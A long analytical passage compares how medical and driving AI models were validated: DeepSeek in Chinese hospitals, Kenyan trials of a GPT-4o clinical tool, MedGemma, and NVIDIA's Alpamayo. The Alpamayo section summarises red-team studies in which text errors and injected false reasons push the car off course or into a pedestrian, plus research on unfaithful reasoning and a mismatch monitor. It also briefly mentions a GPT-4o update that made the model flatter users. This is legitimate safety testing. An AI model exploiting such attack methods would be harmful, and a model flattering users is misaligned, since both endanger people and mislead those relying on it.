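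Announcements may exaggerate how much hospitals used DeepSeek. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* reported that at least 300 hospitals had started using it by early March, and The Wire China cited a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May. But ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, a newsletter article on DeepSeek's adoption across the Chinese economy, doubted that adoption went deep, citing a report that machines with the full model installed were selling poorly while buyers preferred smaller versions. Jiang and colleagues likewise caution that deploying a model does not mean doctors fully use it.

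### The warning in JAMA

In late April 2025, four researchers published a commentary in the American medical journal JAMA asking whether hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". One of them was Wong Tien Yin, an eye specialist who heads Tsinghua University's medical schools. The researchers worried about pressure from "social media discourse" (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025) and about what would happen once doctors began to rely on the model.

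The Star reported concerns that DeepSeek's plausible mistakes would lead to wrong diagnoses if doctors trusted it too much. Careful doctors would have to check the model's answers while treating urgent cases. A doctor's supervision may therefore not make an untested model safe, because doctors may stop checking if it takes as long as doing the work themselves.

They also saw a drawback in running models on local servers, which is one of the main attractions of open weights. A hospital that keeps patient data on site becomes responsible for protecting it, and many hospitals lack the security systems to do so. With a hosted service, the provider would do much of that work.

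The case for early use is that many patients now get poor care. Many Chinese villages have too few doctors, and those they have may be poorly trained. The Wire China cites a 2020 study in The Lancet in which as few as a fifth of village clinicians correctly diagnosed unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. In another study, Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot diagnosed asthma and unstable angina correctly 77% of the time, compared with 25% for doctors in a small city. Patients in such places could reasonably prefer an imperfect model to waiting several years for a trial. However, Ernie Bot also often ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable drugs.

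This argument applies much less to the hospitals in the review. They are the best in the country, and their doctors can usually ask a specialist about a difficult case. Early use there is easier to defend for appointments and paperwork, where staff can correct many errors before they harm anyone. But diagnosis was the most common use, and even paperwork can be dangerous if a wrong dose gets into a patient's record.

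Wong told The Wire China that China needs medical AI, and that a serious accident could destroy public trust and delay its use by years. He complained that the "whole chain" of training, evaluating, testing and monitoring a model in a hospital "has not been clearly defined."

### More studies, but few trials

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, reviewed 353 original articles published between 20 January and 30 November 2025. They rated 24 (6.8%) as high quality, 94 as moderate and 235 as low. Many of the weakest used exam questions, simulated patients or old records from a single hospital.

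In one of the better studies, DeepSeek's V3 model classified liver lesions more accurately than junior radiologists and matched senior ones at diagnosing the most common liver cancer. The study used 300 lesions from past cases and 126 from new ones. Other results were poor. In a moderate-quality study, R1 correctly sorted non-critical emergency patients by urgency only 48% of the time, compared with 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed Google model. One hospital in the earlier review had announced 86% accuracy for a tool that helped patients triage themselves. The two tasks differ, but a hospital using R1 for triage has good reason to repeat the emergency-patient test on its own copy.

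Most of this research did not depend on open weights, because researchers could test closed models in the same way. Researchers compared DeepSeek with other language models, mainly ChatGPT, in 283 of the articles. DeepSeek did better in 126, about as well in 84 and worse in 73.

A study of nursing records is better evidence for the value of open weights. Researchers built a system on DeepSeek that checked nurses' records for mistakes and ran on local servers, so patient data stayed on site. The share of records with omissions fell from 7.2% to 1.8%, and the share with logical inconsistencies fell from 9.4% to 0.7%. Checking each record took about a third as long. The researchers tested a complete system on the kind of work that hospitals had been giving DeepSeek without published evidence.

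Studies of DeepSeek in critically ill patients have continued in 2026. *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model could help junior doctors with 200 consecutive admissions at one hospital. The study used past cases, so DeepSeek's advice could not affect treatment. In *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals' Q&A capabilities*, raters judged DeepSeek's answers to questions about intensive care about as accurate and safe as clinicians' answers, and scores for patient and family satisfaction were higher. Higher satisfaction is valuable to families, but it is not evidence that patients recovered sooner.

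### Benefits and harms to patients

To measure the effect on patients, researchers would need to compare people whose doctors used DeepSeek with similar people whose doctors did not, then count complications, deaths or recoveries. Zhang and colleagues found hardly any trials that measured these outcomes. Of the 176 articles on clinical decisions, nine followed cases forward in time, and two of those were randomised trials.

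The best-known claimed benefit is saved staff time. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a letter to a medical journal, says DeepSeek made patient follow-up 40 times as efficient. The Wire China reports that a hospital in Xuzhou claimed to have cut the time its follow-up calls took from seven hours to ten minutes by having robots phone patients. That is a 42-fold saving, so the letter's figure may come from one hospital rather than 90. The figure measures how quickly the calls were made, not how well they detected patients who were getting worse.

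In trial programmes, local doctors with AI support treated and controlled high blood pressure better, according to Xinhua's *Experts call for broader AI integration in healthcare at national conference*. But the report does not link these results to DeepSeek.

Evidence of harm is also limited. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, a legal paper from late 2025, reports no known malpractice dispute over hospitals' use of DeepSeek. That is mildly reassuring, but a patient may never learn that a model influenced a wrong diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up error-reporting systems, which would give a better count of errors than lawsuits do.

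The clearest examples of dangerous advice come from outside hospitals. HK01's *醫療AI為何「高分低能」？* describes a test by a Hangzhou company that sells medical imaging AI. The testers asked about a feverish eight-kilogram child whose parents had only a 150-milligram paracetamol suppository. DeepSeek suggested cutting it up, which is unsafe because the pieces may contain uneven doses and the rough edge can injure the child. The company gains from showing that general models are unfit for medicine, but a hospital can check the finding by asking its own system the same question.

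### Rules for hospitals

China has no single law on medical AI, but existing rules already limited some uses when R1 came out. Rules on online medical care from 2022 forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically, as OhmyNews notes. Software that meets the legal definition of a medical device must follow the rules for devices, and the official device catalogue includes diagnostic decision support and treatment planning, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026).

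These rules fit a company selling a finished product better than a hospital setting up a downloaded model. VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc tăng tốc thương mại hóa thiết bị y tế* (2026) reported that the medical products regulator had approved more than 110 deep-learning products in its highest risk class by October 2025, but that no large medical AI model entered its priority review for innovative devices until 2026. Jiang and colleagues found that China's 2023 rules on generative AI mostly bound the companies that provide models and placed few direct limits on how hospitals tested and used them. This was a serious gap, because a hospital that downloads a model does much of the work that a provider would otherwise do.

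The government has since both promoted medical AI and tightened the rules. In November 2025, five agencies announced a plan to spread it across urban and rural institutions by 2030, according to Caixin's *China unveils ambitious plan to weave AI into healthcare system* (2025). In August 2026, China issued guidelines that require rigorous clinical validation before an AI system can help doctors make diagnoses, according to *Newsletter Healthcare* (2026) from the Italian Trade Agency's Beijing office. Hospitals must also tell patients about the use of AI and have an independent ethics committee review software updates.

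Later that month, a national ethics committee published separate guidelines for research on AI that reads medical scans. They forbid researchers from exaggerating a model's performance or using its output as a final diagnosis, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026). The guidelines do not cover text models such as R1 when used to draft records or suggest treatment.

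The validation requirement addresses the main weakness in the 2025 deployments, but it came 18 months after the first hospital in the review announced it was using DeepSeek. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reported in October that more hospitals are developing their own language models. Any of these models that help doctors with diagnosis will also need clinical validation.

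## Medical validation compared: a closed model in Kenyan clinics and Google's open MedGemma

The kind of clinical validation China now requires takes far longer than the three weeks in which the first Chinese hospitals adopted DeepSeek. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a tool built on a closed model, in two large studies. AI Consult sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a warning if the model finds a possible mistake. Google's MedGemma is an open-weight alternative that developers can adapt for medical use.

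### The study with OpenAI

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult checks the record as the officer fills it in. A green tick means it found no problems, a yellow bell offers advice the officer can ignore, and a red pop-up appears when the officer has to acknowledge a warning before continuing. The officer still makes every decision. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby who seemed to have a cold. The tool flagged his fast heart rate, the officer listened to his chest and heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

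From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, put the total at 39,849 visits, although their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. These are the approximate error rates from March onwards, worked out from the reductions the researchers report:

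| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

Even with the tool, the panel found a treatment error in about half of visits. But two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. This disagreement affected both groups, so the difference between their error rates is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

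It is less clear that patients benefited. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group. That gap could easily be chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Staff filed 12 safety reports, and the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of them. One patient died in each group, and AI Consult had raised red alerts in both cases. Clinicians in the comparison group couldn't see the alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician in the AI Consult group saw them, because they did not yet appear reliably.

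Getting clinicians to act on the warnings took a lot of work. AI Consult also ran silently in the comparison group and logged the alerts it would have shown. In the first few weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. This was partly because the tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to rework it to answer in under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when a warning was too late. Penda coached them to write as they went, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors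 grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which reduced the risk of bias, but OpenAI sells the model and had an obvious interest in the result.

### The randomised trial

A more independent trial followed, sponsored by PATH, a global health non-profit, and funded by the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients who joined between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and counted treatment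 failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a death.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The broadcaster WEMU reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

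The trial did confirm that clinicians' notes improved. Six Kenyan family doctors rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had the tool. The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe. Officers disregarded the advice in 23% of these cases. The trial included no extra incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, while antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents.

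Penda began using a language model with patients more than two years before the trial results came out, so keeping the model closed did not make it wait for this evidence. It introduced an earlier version of AI Consult in February 2024 and found no harmful advice in an audit of 100 cases after clinicians had started using it. The introduction of the second version did produce evidence, because half of Penda's clinicians went without the tool.

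### What Google tested and left to others

Google released the first MedGemma models in May 2025 (Mahvar, 2025, *Integrating MedGemma into clinical workflows just got easier!*). The 4-billion-parameter model reads text and images, while the 27-billion-parameter one handled only text until July. Google built both from its general-purpose Gemma 3 models and trained them on medical exam questions. It also trained the smaller one on more than 33 million medical images paired with text, most of them small patches of tissue slides.

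Most of Google's own tests used exam questions, stored images or simulated patients. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 87.7% on a set of medical licensing questions, compared with 74.9% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size and 86.5% for GPT-4o. In the test closest to clinical work, one chest radiologist, who knew which reports came from the model, compared MedGemma's reports on 306 X-rays with the original reports. The radiologist thought 81% of MedGemma's reports would have led to the same or a better clinical decision. When the X-ray was abnormal, the radiologist judged only 49% to be at least as good as the original.

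Google doesn't present any of this as clinical validation. Its developer guide, *MedGemma*, says the model "isn't yet clinical-grade" at interpreting images and asks developers to validate whatever they build. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) require anyone who distributes the model or an adapted version to seek any applicable regulatory approval. They also prohibit any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device.

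These terms protect Google from responsibility for products it has never seen. They also have a practical reason, since Google can't test future fine-tuned models on patients in clinics it doesn't know about. However, the terms leave a small clinic to do work that a device company would normally give to a specialist team.

### MedGemma outside Google

Outsiders began testing MedGemma in May 2025, the month it was released. InfoQ (2025) reported that the clinician Vikas Gaur gave the smaller model a chest X-ray from a patient with confirmed tuberculosis, and the model described it as normal. This was a relevant test and a serious error, but one X-ray can't show how often the model makes it, and Gaur didn't need open weights to find it.

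By July, more organised testing had begun. BiopharmaTrend's *Google Expands MedGemma Collection With Multimodal Health AI Models for Open Development* lists a Taiwanese hospital studying how the model handled medical literature in traditional Chinese and an Indian company checking the model's reliability. In January 2026, Google announced a $100,000 contest (Golden and Mahvar, 2026, *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*). It asked entrants to build applications, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss contest had asked its entrants to find flaws.

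Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* reports that by then developers had downloaded MedGemma more than 10 million times and made over 1,000 specialised versions. Jacaranda Health had adapted it for a text-message service in Tanzania that lets mothers report symptoms and receive nurse-approved advice. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi was building and evaluating tools for triage and skin screening. Google gave no clinical results for any of these projects. Mint's *Google introduces MedGemma 2* (2026) adds that more than 2,000 publications had cited the research, but that figure doesn't show how many of them evaluated the model.

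This does not make MedGemma's validation slow compared with the Kenyan trial. GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The study with OpenAI appeared 14 months after that release, and the trial about 26 months after it. MedGemma had been public for about 19 months when Google released its successor, and trials of MedGemma may be under way.

The two cases also cannot show whether open or closed models reach tested medical use sooner. AI Consult is a finished tool, while MedGemma is a component that someone has to build into one. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017, had already used simpler automated reminders, and had OpenAI's help and a well-funded trial, none of which a rural clinic with a downloaded model has.

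A fairer comparison would test an open and a closed model in the same tool. Korom and colleagues designed AI Consult to work with any model, so Penda could randomly assign some clinicians a version that uses an open model. Researchers could start more cheaply by testing models on notes from past visits. Agweyu and colleagues have published their full instructions to GPT-4o and plan to release anonymised data from the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed. Anybody could then run MedGemma on the same notes and compare its warnings with GPT-4o's.

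### One adaptation, step by step

Suppose a network of clinics wants MedGemma to flag possible tuberculosis on chest X-rays, the task it failed in Gaur's test.

| Step | What takes the time | Do open weights shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model | Getting access and trying it on local X-rays | Yes, especially if the images can't leave the clinic |
| Fine-tune it | Labelling X-rays and training | Yes, compared with building a model from scratch |
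| Test on held-out cases | Collecting confirmed cases | No |
| Run it silently beside clinicians | Waiting for new patients | No |
| Run a trial | Recruiting and following up patients | No |
| Seek approval | Preparing evidence and waiting for the regulator | No |

The clinics can download the smaller model and try it on their own X-rays within days, since it runs on a single graphics processor. A closed model may be just as quick to try if the clinics are allowed to send images to its provider.

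Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on X-rays. Shetty, Golden and colleagues (2024) argue in *Health AI Developer Foundations* that most developers can't afford the computing, data and expert labelling needed to build a medical model from scratch. But it's hard to predict how much fine-tuning will help. The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open-source AI model suite for medical applications* reports that fine-tuning raised MedGemma's score for classifying tissue from 32.8 to 94.5, but its score for writing X-ray reports only from 29.5 to 30.3. A hosted fine-tuning service that accepted medical images could save as much time as fine-tuning an open model.

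The clinics then need X-rays from patients whose images weren't used in training. If the test set includes 100 people with tuberculosis and the model detects 90, its true detection rate is probably between 83% and 94%. If 2% of the clinics' X-rays show tuberculosis, the clinics will have to go through about 5,000 X-rays to find those 100 people. They also have to count false alarms, because clinicians will stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

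In a silent run, the model reads each new X-ray but nobody sees its answer, so mistakes can't affect care. Penda used this method in its comparison group. In Uganda, a different AI system, which diagnoses fevers, ran for four months before health workers could see its interpretations. iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* reports that supplies ran short, devices underperformed and internet connections failed, so the pilot tested fewer patients than expected. An exam score can't reveal these problems, which delay open and closed models alike.

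The next step is a trial of whether patients do better when clinicians can see the warnings. Penda's trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, but the results came about 16 months after PATH (2025) announced it in March. Approval depends on the country and the tool. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, but it might take a different view of software that looks for a disease on an X-ray. Under Google's terms, the clinics or their supplier would have to apply for approval.

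So open weights mainly save time on the first two steps. That could determine whether a small team starts, but a team that does every step will spend most of its time waiting for patients, whether its model is open or closed.

### Keeping a validated version

The clinics will want to keep the model they tested. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results are tied to a specific version of GPT-4o and describe them as a benchmark for its time. It is unclear which version they tested. They call it the May 2025 release, but the trial enrolled its first patients in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong. OpenAI also updated the GPT-4o behind ChatGPT in April, which made it flatter users, though the researchers report no effect on AI Consult.

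GPT-4o was two years old when the results came out. Penda can easily switch AI Consult to a newer model, which may well catch more mistakes. But the newer model may also answer more slowly or raise more false alarms, so Penda would have to test the tool again. During the first study, Penda preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer because a warning has to arrive before the patient leaves the room. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, Penda would have to switch even if it hadn't finished testing a replacement.

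A clinic with a downloaded model can choose when to switch versions. If it had started validating MedGemma in May 2025 and taken 16 months, it would have finished in September 2026, eight months after MedGemma 1.5 came out. It could keep using the version it had tested while running the newer one silently on the same patients, but it would also keep the old version's mistakes in the meantime. A fixed model's performance can still change, since a new X-ray machine or a different mix of patients can make the original results less applicable.

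The clinic can lose the right to keep the model even after downloading it. Google can end the licence if a user breaks the terms, or if Google reasonably decides that a regulator may treat Google as the manufacturer because of how that user has applied the model. The clinic would then have to delete every copy, including its fine-tuned version. It should settle this with a lawyer before it starts a trial of the model.

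## Alpamayo: an open driving model that outsiders tested before it was licensed for commercial use

Clinics that want to test MedGemma have to wait for patients, but developers of self-driving cars can do much of their early testing in a simulator, where they can drive through the same junction a hundred times without hurting anybody. NVIDIA published a simulator alongside Alpamayo, its family of open-weight driving models. It released the first model for research in January 2026, and outside teams published tests before NVIDIA allowed commercial use of the whole family in August. Supporters of open release describe roughly this order, with outside testing before commercial use. The order was reversed with DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals.

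### What NVIDIA published

An Alpamayo model takes in video from cameras around a car, a record of the car's recent movements, and text such as an instruction to turn left. It produces a 64-point path for the next 6.4 seconds and a written reason for choosing it, such as slowing down because the light ahead is red. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the family, the larger part of the model reads the images and writes the reason. A smaller part then plans the path from the larger part's internal activity.

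The written reason is the model's main appeal. NVIDIA says engineers can use it to tell whether a failure came from what the model perceived, how it reasoned or how it acted. The company used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to make the path match the reason more closely. It reports that this raised consistency between the two by 37% in the first model.

The simulator, AlpaSim, allows closed-loop testing, which is more demanding than open-loop testing. In an open-loop test, a model plans a path from recorded driving, and the tester compares that path with the one the human driver took. A bad plan doesn't affect what the model sees next, because the next image comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planned path and generates what its cameras would then see. If the car drifts slightly off line, the model has to correct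 it, as it would on a road.

NVIDIA also published 1,700 hours of driving data from 25 countries, along with instructions and code for fine-tuning and compressing the models. It kept the training data private: about 80,000 hours of driving for the first two models and 115,000 for the third. The licence for the public data allows companies to use it only to develop driving systems with NVIDIA's technology, which suits NVIDIA because it sells the computers such systems run on. Their permission expires 12 months after they download the data.

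Other developers have used the simulator for their own models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology report results from it in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026).

### From research to commercial use

NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 5 January 2026. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), the company designed it for researchers and promised options for commercial use in later models. By May NVIDIA had added Alpamayo 1.5, a model of the same size trained with more reinforcement learning.

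On 31 May NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters and uses cameras facing in every direction. Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reported that NVIDIA had also released AlpaGym, a tool for training models inside the simulator, and that the new model's weights would follow in the summer. NVIDIA released the weights on 4 August under a licence that lets companies adapt the model and sell the result. It applied the same licence to the two older models, which it had first introduced for research and development.

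For seven months, a university could download Alpamayo and test it, but a carmaker could not lawfully put it in a product without further permission. This resembles staged release, except that NVIDIA restricted use of the weights rather than access to them. This allowed many more testers than the four organisations Thinking Machines invited to examine Inkling. The restriction would have been a poor safeguard against somebody willing to ignore the licence, but carmakers have lawyers to help them comply with it. NVIDIA does not seem to have made commercial use conditional on what the testers found.

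### Errors in the text

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, May 2026) tested how small errors in text that don't change its meaning affect Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. Voice recognition would sometimes introduce such errors if passengers one day told their cars where to go. The researchers work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and at Qualcomm, which competes with NVIDIA to sell chips to carmakers.

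The researchers used 195 recorded scenes for open-loop tests and 50 clips in AlpaSim for closed-loop tests. They kept the camera images the same and changed only the text. In AlpaSim, the errors pushed the car off course in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. A run counted as off course if, for a sustained period, the car was farther from the human driver's path than it had been with clean text. These runs did not necessarily end in a crash, but collisions, driving off the road and driving in the wrong lane became more common.

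The test was also harsher than a single misheard command would be, because the researchers added new errors each time the model made a plan, which happens many times during a drive. Both models largely ignored openly dangerous instructions when the text had no added errors.

The researchers also found a partial remedy, a short program that tidies the text and corrects misspelt words against a small vocabulary. In open-loop tests, it cut the success rate of attacks meant to change Alpamayo 1's reasons from 84% to 43%. Anyone who builds on the model can add such a program without waiting for NVIDIA, though the researchers warn that it would not stop an attacker who adapted to it.

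Teymoorianfard and colleagues deliberately used only the model's inputs and outputs, so NVIDIA could in principle have supported the same study through a hosted service. But running the model themselves let them measure its speed, and they found that planning time increased with the length of the written reason. The team that adapted GPT-3.5 for driving could not measure this through OpenAI's service. Teymoorianfard and colleagues say they chose Alpamayo partly because its data and simulator were public, and they knew of no other driving model from industry that offered the same combination.

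### Whether the reasons explain the driving

A model could write a sensible reason for a driving decision but base the decision on something else. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *VLADriveBench* by replacing Alpamayo's written reason with one of their own and having the model plan a path from that reason and the same images. This test requires the weights, because the tester has to interrupt the model after it writes its reason and before it plans a path. The researchers work at Uber, which NVIDIA lists among the companies interested in Alpamayo, so this was a test by a possible deployer.

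The replacement reasons had a strong effect on Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty simulated road, a false reason about a car ahead made the vehicle travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. The team then placed a pedestrian near the kerb and gave the model the false reason that the road was clear. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it had always stopped when the model wrote its own reason. When the pedestrian stood in the centre, the vehicle hit them in three of four trials. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the vehicle stopped every time, apparently because the car was too obvious for the false reason to matter.

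A second model, ORION, shows why access to the weights was useful. Its reasons matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did, so someone who read only its outputs would have trusted its reasons more. But when the researchers replaced a reason with a repeated meaningless word, ORION shortened its planned path even more than it had with a sensible reason to brake. Its reasons and its driving agreed mostly because both depended on the same images.

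If the model's reason influences the path, a false reason can cause a crash, but if it has no influence, engineers can't rely on it to explain a crash. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false reasons before they reach the part of the model that plans the path.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers write that licensing restrictions kept them from testing Alpamayo on the kind of driving it was trained for, so they used CARLA, an older simulator with images like a video game's. Alpamayo is probably worse at interpreting these images and relies more on the text. The results are therefore upper bounds, and the researchers asked developers with better access to repeat the experiment. Although Alpamayo's weights were free to download, the licensing restrictions made this safety test less informative.

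Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined the reasons Alpamayo 1.5 writes when nobody interferes with it. They collected 150 reasons and the accompanying paths in AlpaSim, then judged by hand whether each reason fitted the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. A third of the reasons failed, mostly because the model described something that was not there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane.

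The failures were concentrated in harder manoeuvres:

| What the reason proposed | Reliable reasons |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Following the car in front | 40 of 52 |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Speeding up to overtake | 3 of 10 |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 |

Even when the reason was reliable, the path did not match it in 26 of 100 cases. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched their reasons. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, and Yu and colleagues built a monitor to detect it. The best version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but it also raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. They deliberately chose varied scenes, and one person labelled most of them, so the failure rates may not hold for ordinary driving. They used Alpamayo because other researchers could reproduce every case with its public weights and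 AlpaSim.

These results are more compatible than they may seem. On Uber's empty road, the images contained nothing strong enough to outweigh a false warning. In ordinary traffic, the model has plenty of other information to use, and its path can differ from the reason it writes. The reason can influence the driving without reliably explaining it, so an engineer investigating a crash would still have to check the reason against the video and the path.

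### Turning a corner

The most basic test came in November. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, a title that is Chinese slang for "utterly awful", tested whether leading driving models could make a roughly right-angled turn at a junction. The researchers work at Southeast University in Nanjing and Chery, a Chinese carmaker. They took 269 turns from AlpaSim and two simulators that NVIDIA did not make. These are the shares that Alpamayo 1.5 completed properly, with a replay of the original human drive for comparison:

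| Simulator | Turns | Alpamayo 1.5 | Human drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | 57 | 66% | 100% |
| HUGSIM | 99, each from eight starting positions | 42% | 88% |
| Odyssey | 113 | 28% | 89% |

Alpamayo did best in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator. It had not simply memorised the turns, because at least 46 of the 57 came from recordings NVIDIA had kept out of training, and the team found none of the 57 in the training data. Most other models also did best in the simulator their makers had used. A carmaker that tested Alpamayo only in AlpaSim would probably overestimate how well it drives elsewhere.

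However, the other two scores may slightly understate the model's performance. Odyssey does not provide the camera views that Alpamayo needs, so the team had to construct them, which left up to 40% of one view black. But a carmaker that mounts its cameras differently will have a similar problem.

Gao and colleagues also reported difficulty getting the published software to work. The program that NVIDIA supplies for running Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim gave unusable plans on their machine until they changed how it read images, and AlpaSim's scoring code measured one distance wrongly. Even after fixing both faults, they could not check their overall score against NVIDIA's, because the company had used more scenes and a different metric. A team with only a paper and a hosted model would have struggled to find these problems.

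The same team also used AlpaSim to improve openpilot, an open model designed to keep a car in its lane. Retraining 5% of its parameters raised the share of AlpaSim turns it completed from 19% to 76%, a higher share than Alpamayo's. Collecting the simulated driving data took about 28 hours, and the final training took about one hour on a single graphics processor. Openpilot also completed more turns in the other two simulators, where the team had not trained it, but it still failed about half of them.

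### What NVIDIA did with the findings

| | Alpamayo |
|---|---|
| Release for research | 5 January 2026 |
| First relevant outside test | By May 2026 |
| Fix available | May 2026 for errors in text, but only a partial one |
| Commercial licence | 4 August 2026 |
| Deployment in production cars | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |

There is little public sign that the outside tests changed Alpamayo. NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Super in the same month that ReasonBreak appeared and before Uber's study, so neither is likely to have influenced its design. NVIDIA's August announcement of the commercial licence does not mention the findings, and the company gave businesses more freedom to use the two models in which the tests had found problems. It also continued to recommend using the written reasons in safety validation.

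One fault has been officially corrected. AlpaSim's public code now measures the distance properly, though it is unclear whether Gao's team or someone else reported the error. NVIDIA may also have used the other findings privately.

The old tests still look relevant to the new model because it performs much like its predecessors. In NVIDIA's own open-loop test, the closest of six attempts by the better of the two earlier models missed the human driver's path by an average of 0.916 metres. Alpamayo 2 Super, which is more than three times the size, missed it by 0.911 metres. Its AlpaSim score was 1.50, compared with 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5, but the margins of error overlap. Somebody should still repeat the tests of the written reasons on the new model, since these scores don't measure whether the reasons are true.

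Researchers at Uber, Chery and Qualcomm, which build cars, run them or supply their parts, did much of the testing. These companies might deploy a driving model themselves, so the work would be useful even if NVIDIA ignored every finding. They tested the model on driving and published what they found, whereas academic studies of DeepSeek in China often tested uses that the hospitals did not have.

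### From the teacher to the car

Outsiders tested different models from the ones NVIDIA expects to drive customers' cars. Alpamayo 2 Super needed about 70 gigabytes of memory in NVIDIA's tests, while the company's in-car computer has 64. NVIDIA describes the published models as teachers that run in a data centre. A carmaker distils one of them into a smaller student model, which drives the car. Alpamayo 1, which is smaller than Alpamayo 2 Super, drove on city streets in NVIDIA's road tests, but the company does not offer it as finished in-car software.

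A carmaker can't assume that the teacher's test results apply to its student. If the student takes no text from passengers, the errors studied in ReasonBreak don't apply to it. A student trained on the teacher's written reasoning may copy the teacher's error of detecting cars that aren't there. It might also lose some of the teacher's skill in rare situations, which are the main reason for using such a large teacher. The carmaker then compresses the student and connects it to other safety systems, and either step can change how the car behaves.

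The tests carry over to a student model more easily than their results do. A carmaker can put its student through the same turns in AlpaSim or, if the student writes out its reasons, check its paths with the University of Virginia's monitor. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (November 2026) treats larger models as a foundation for smaller ones that can run inside a car.

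Any published model can fail badly when moved to a new vehicle. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Benchmark* at Toyota's North American research arm and the University of North Texas, using open models other than Alpamayo. One model, which detects nearby vehicles from camera images, scored only 0.041 out of 1 on a set of five cameras unlike those it was trained with, even when given the cameras' exact positions. It still relied on assumptions about camera height and timing from its original car. After the researchers corrected these, without retraining the model, it scored 0.420.

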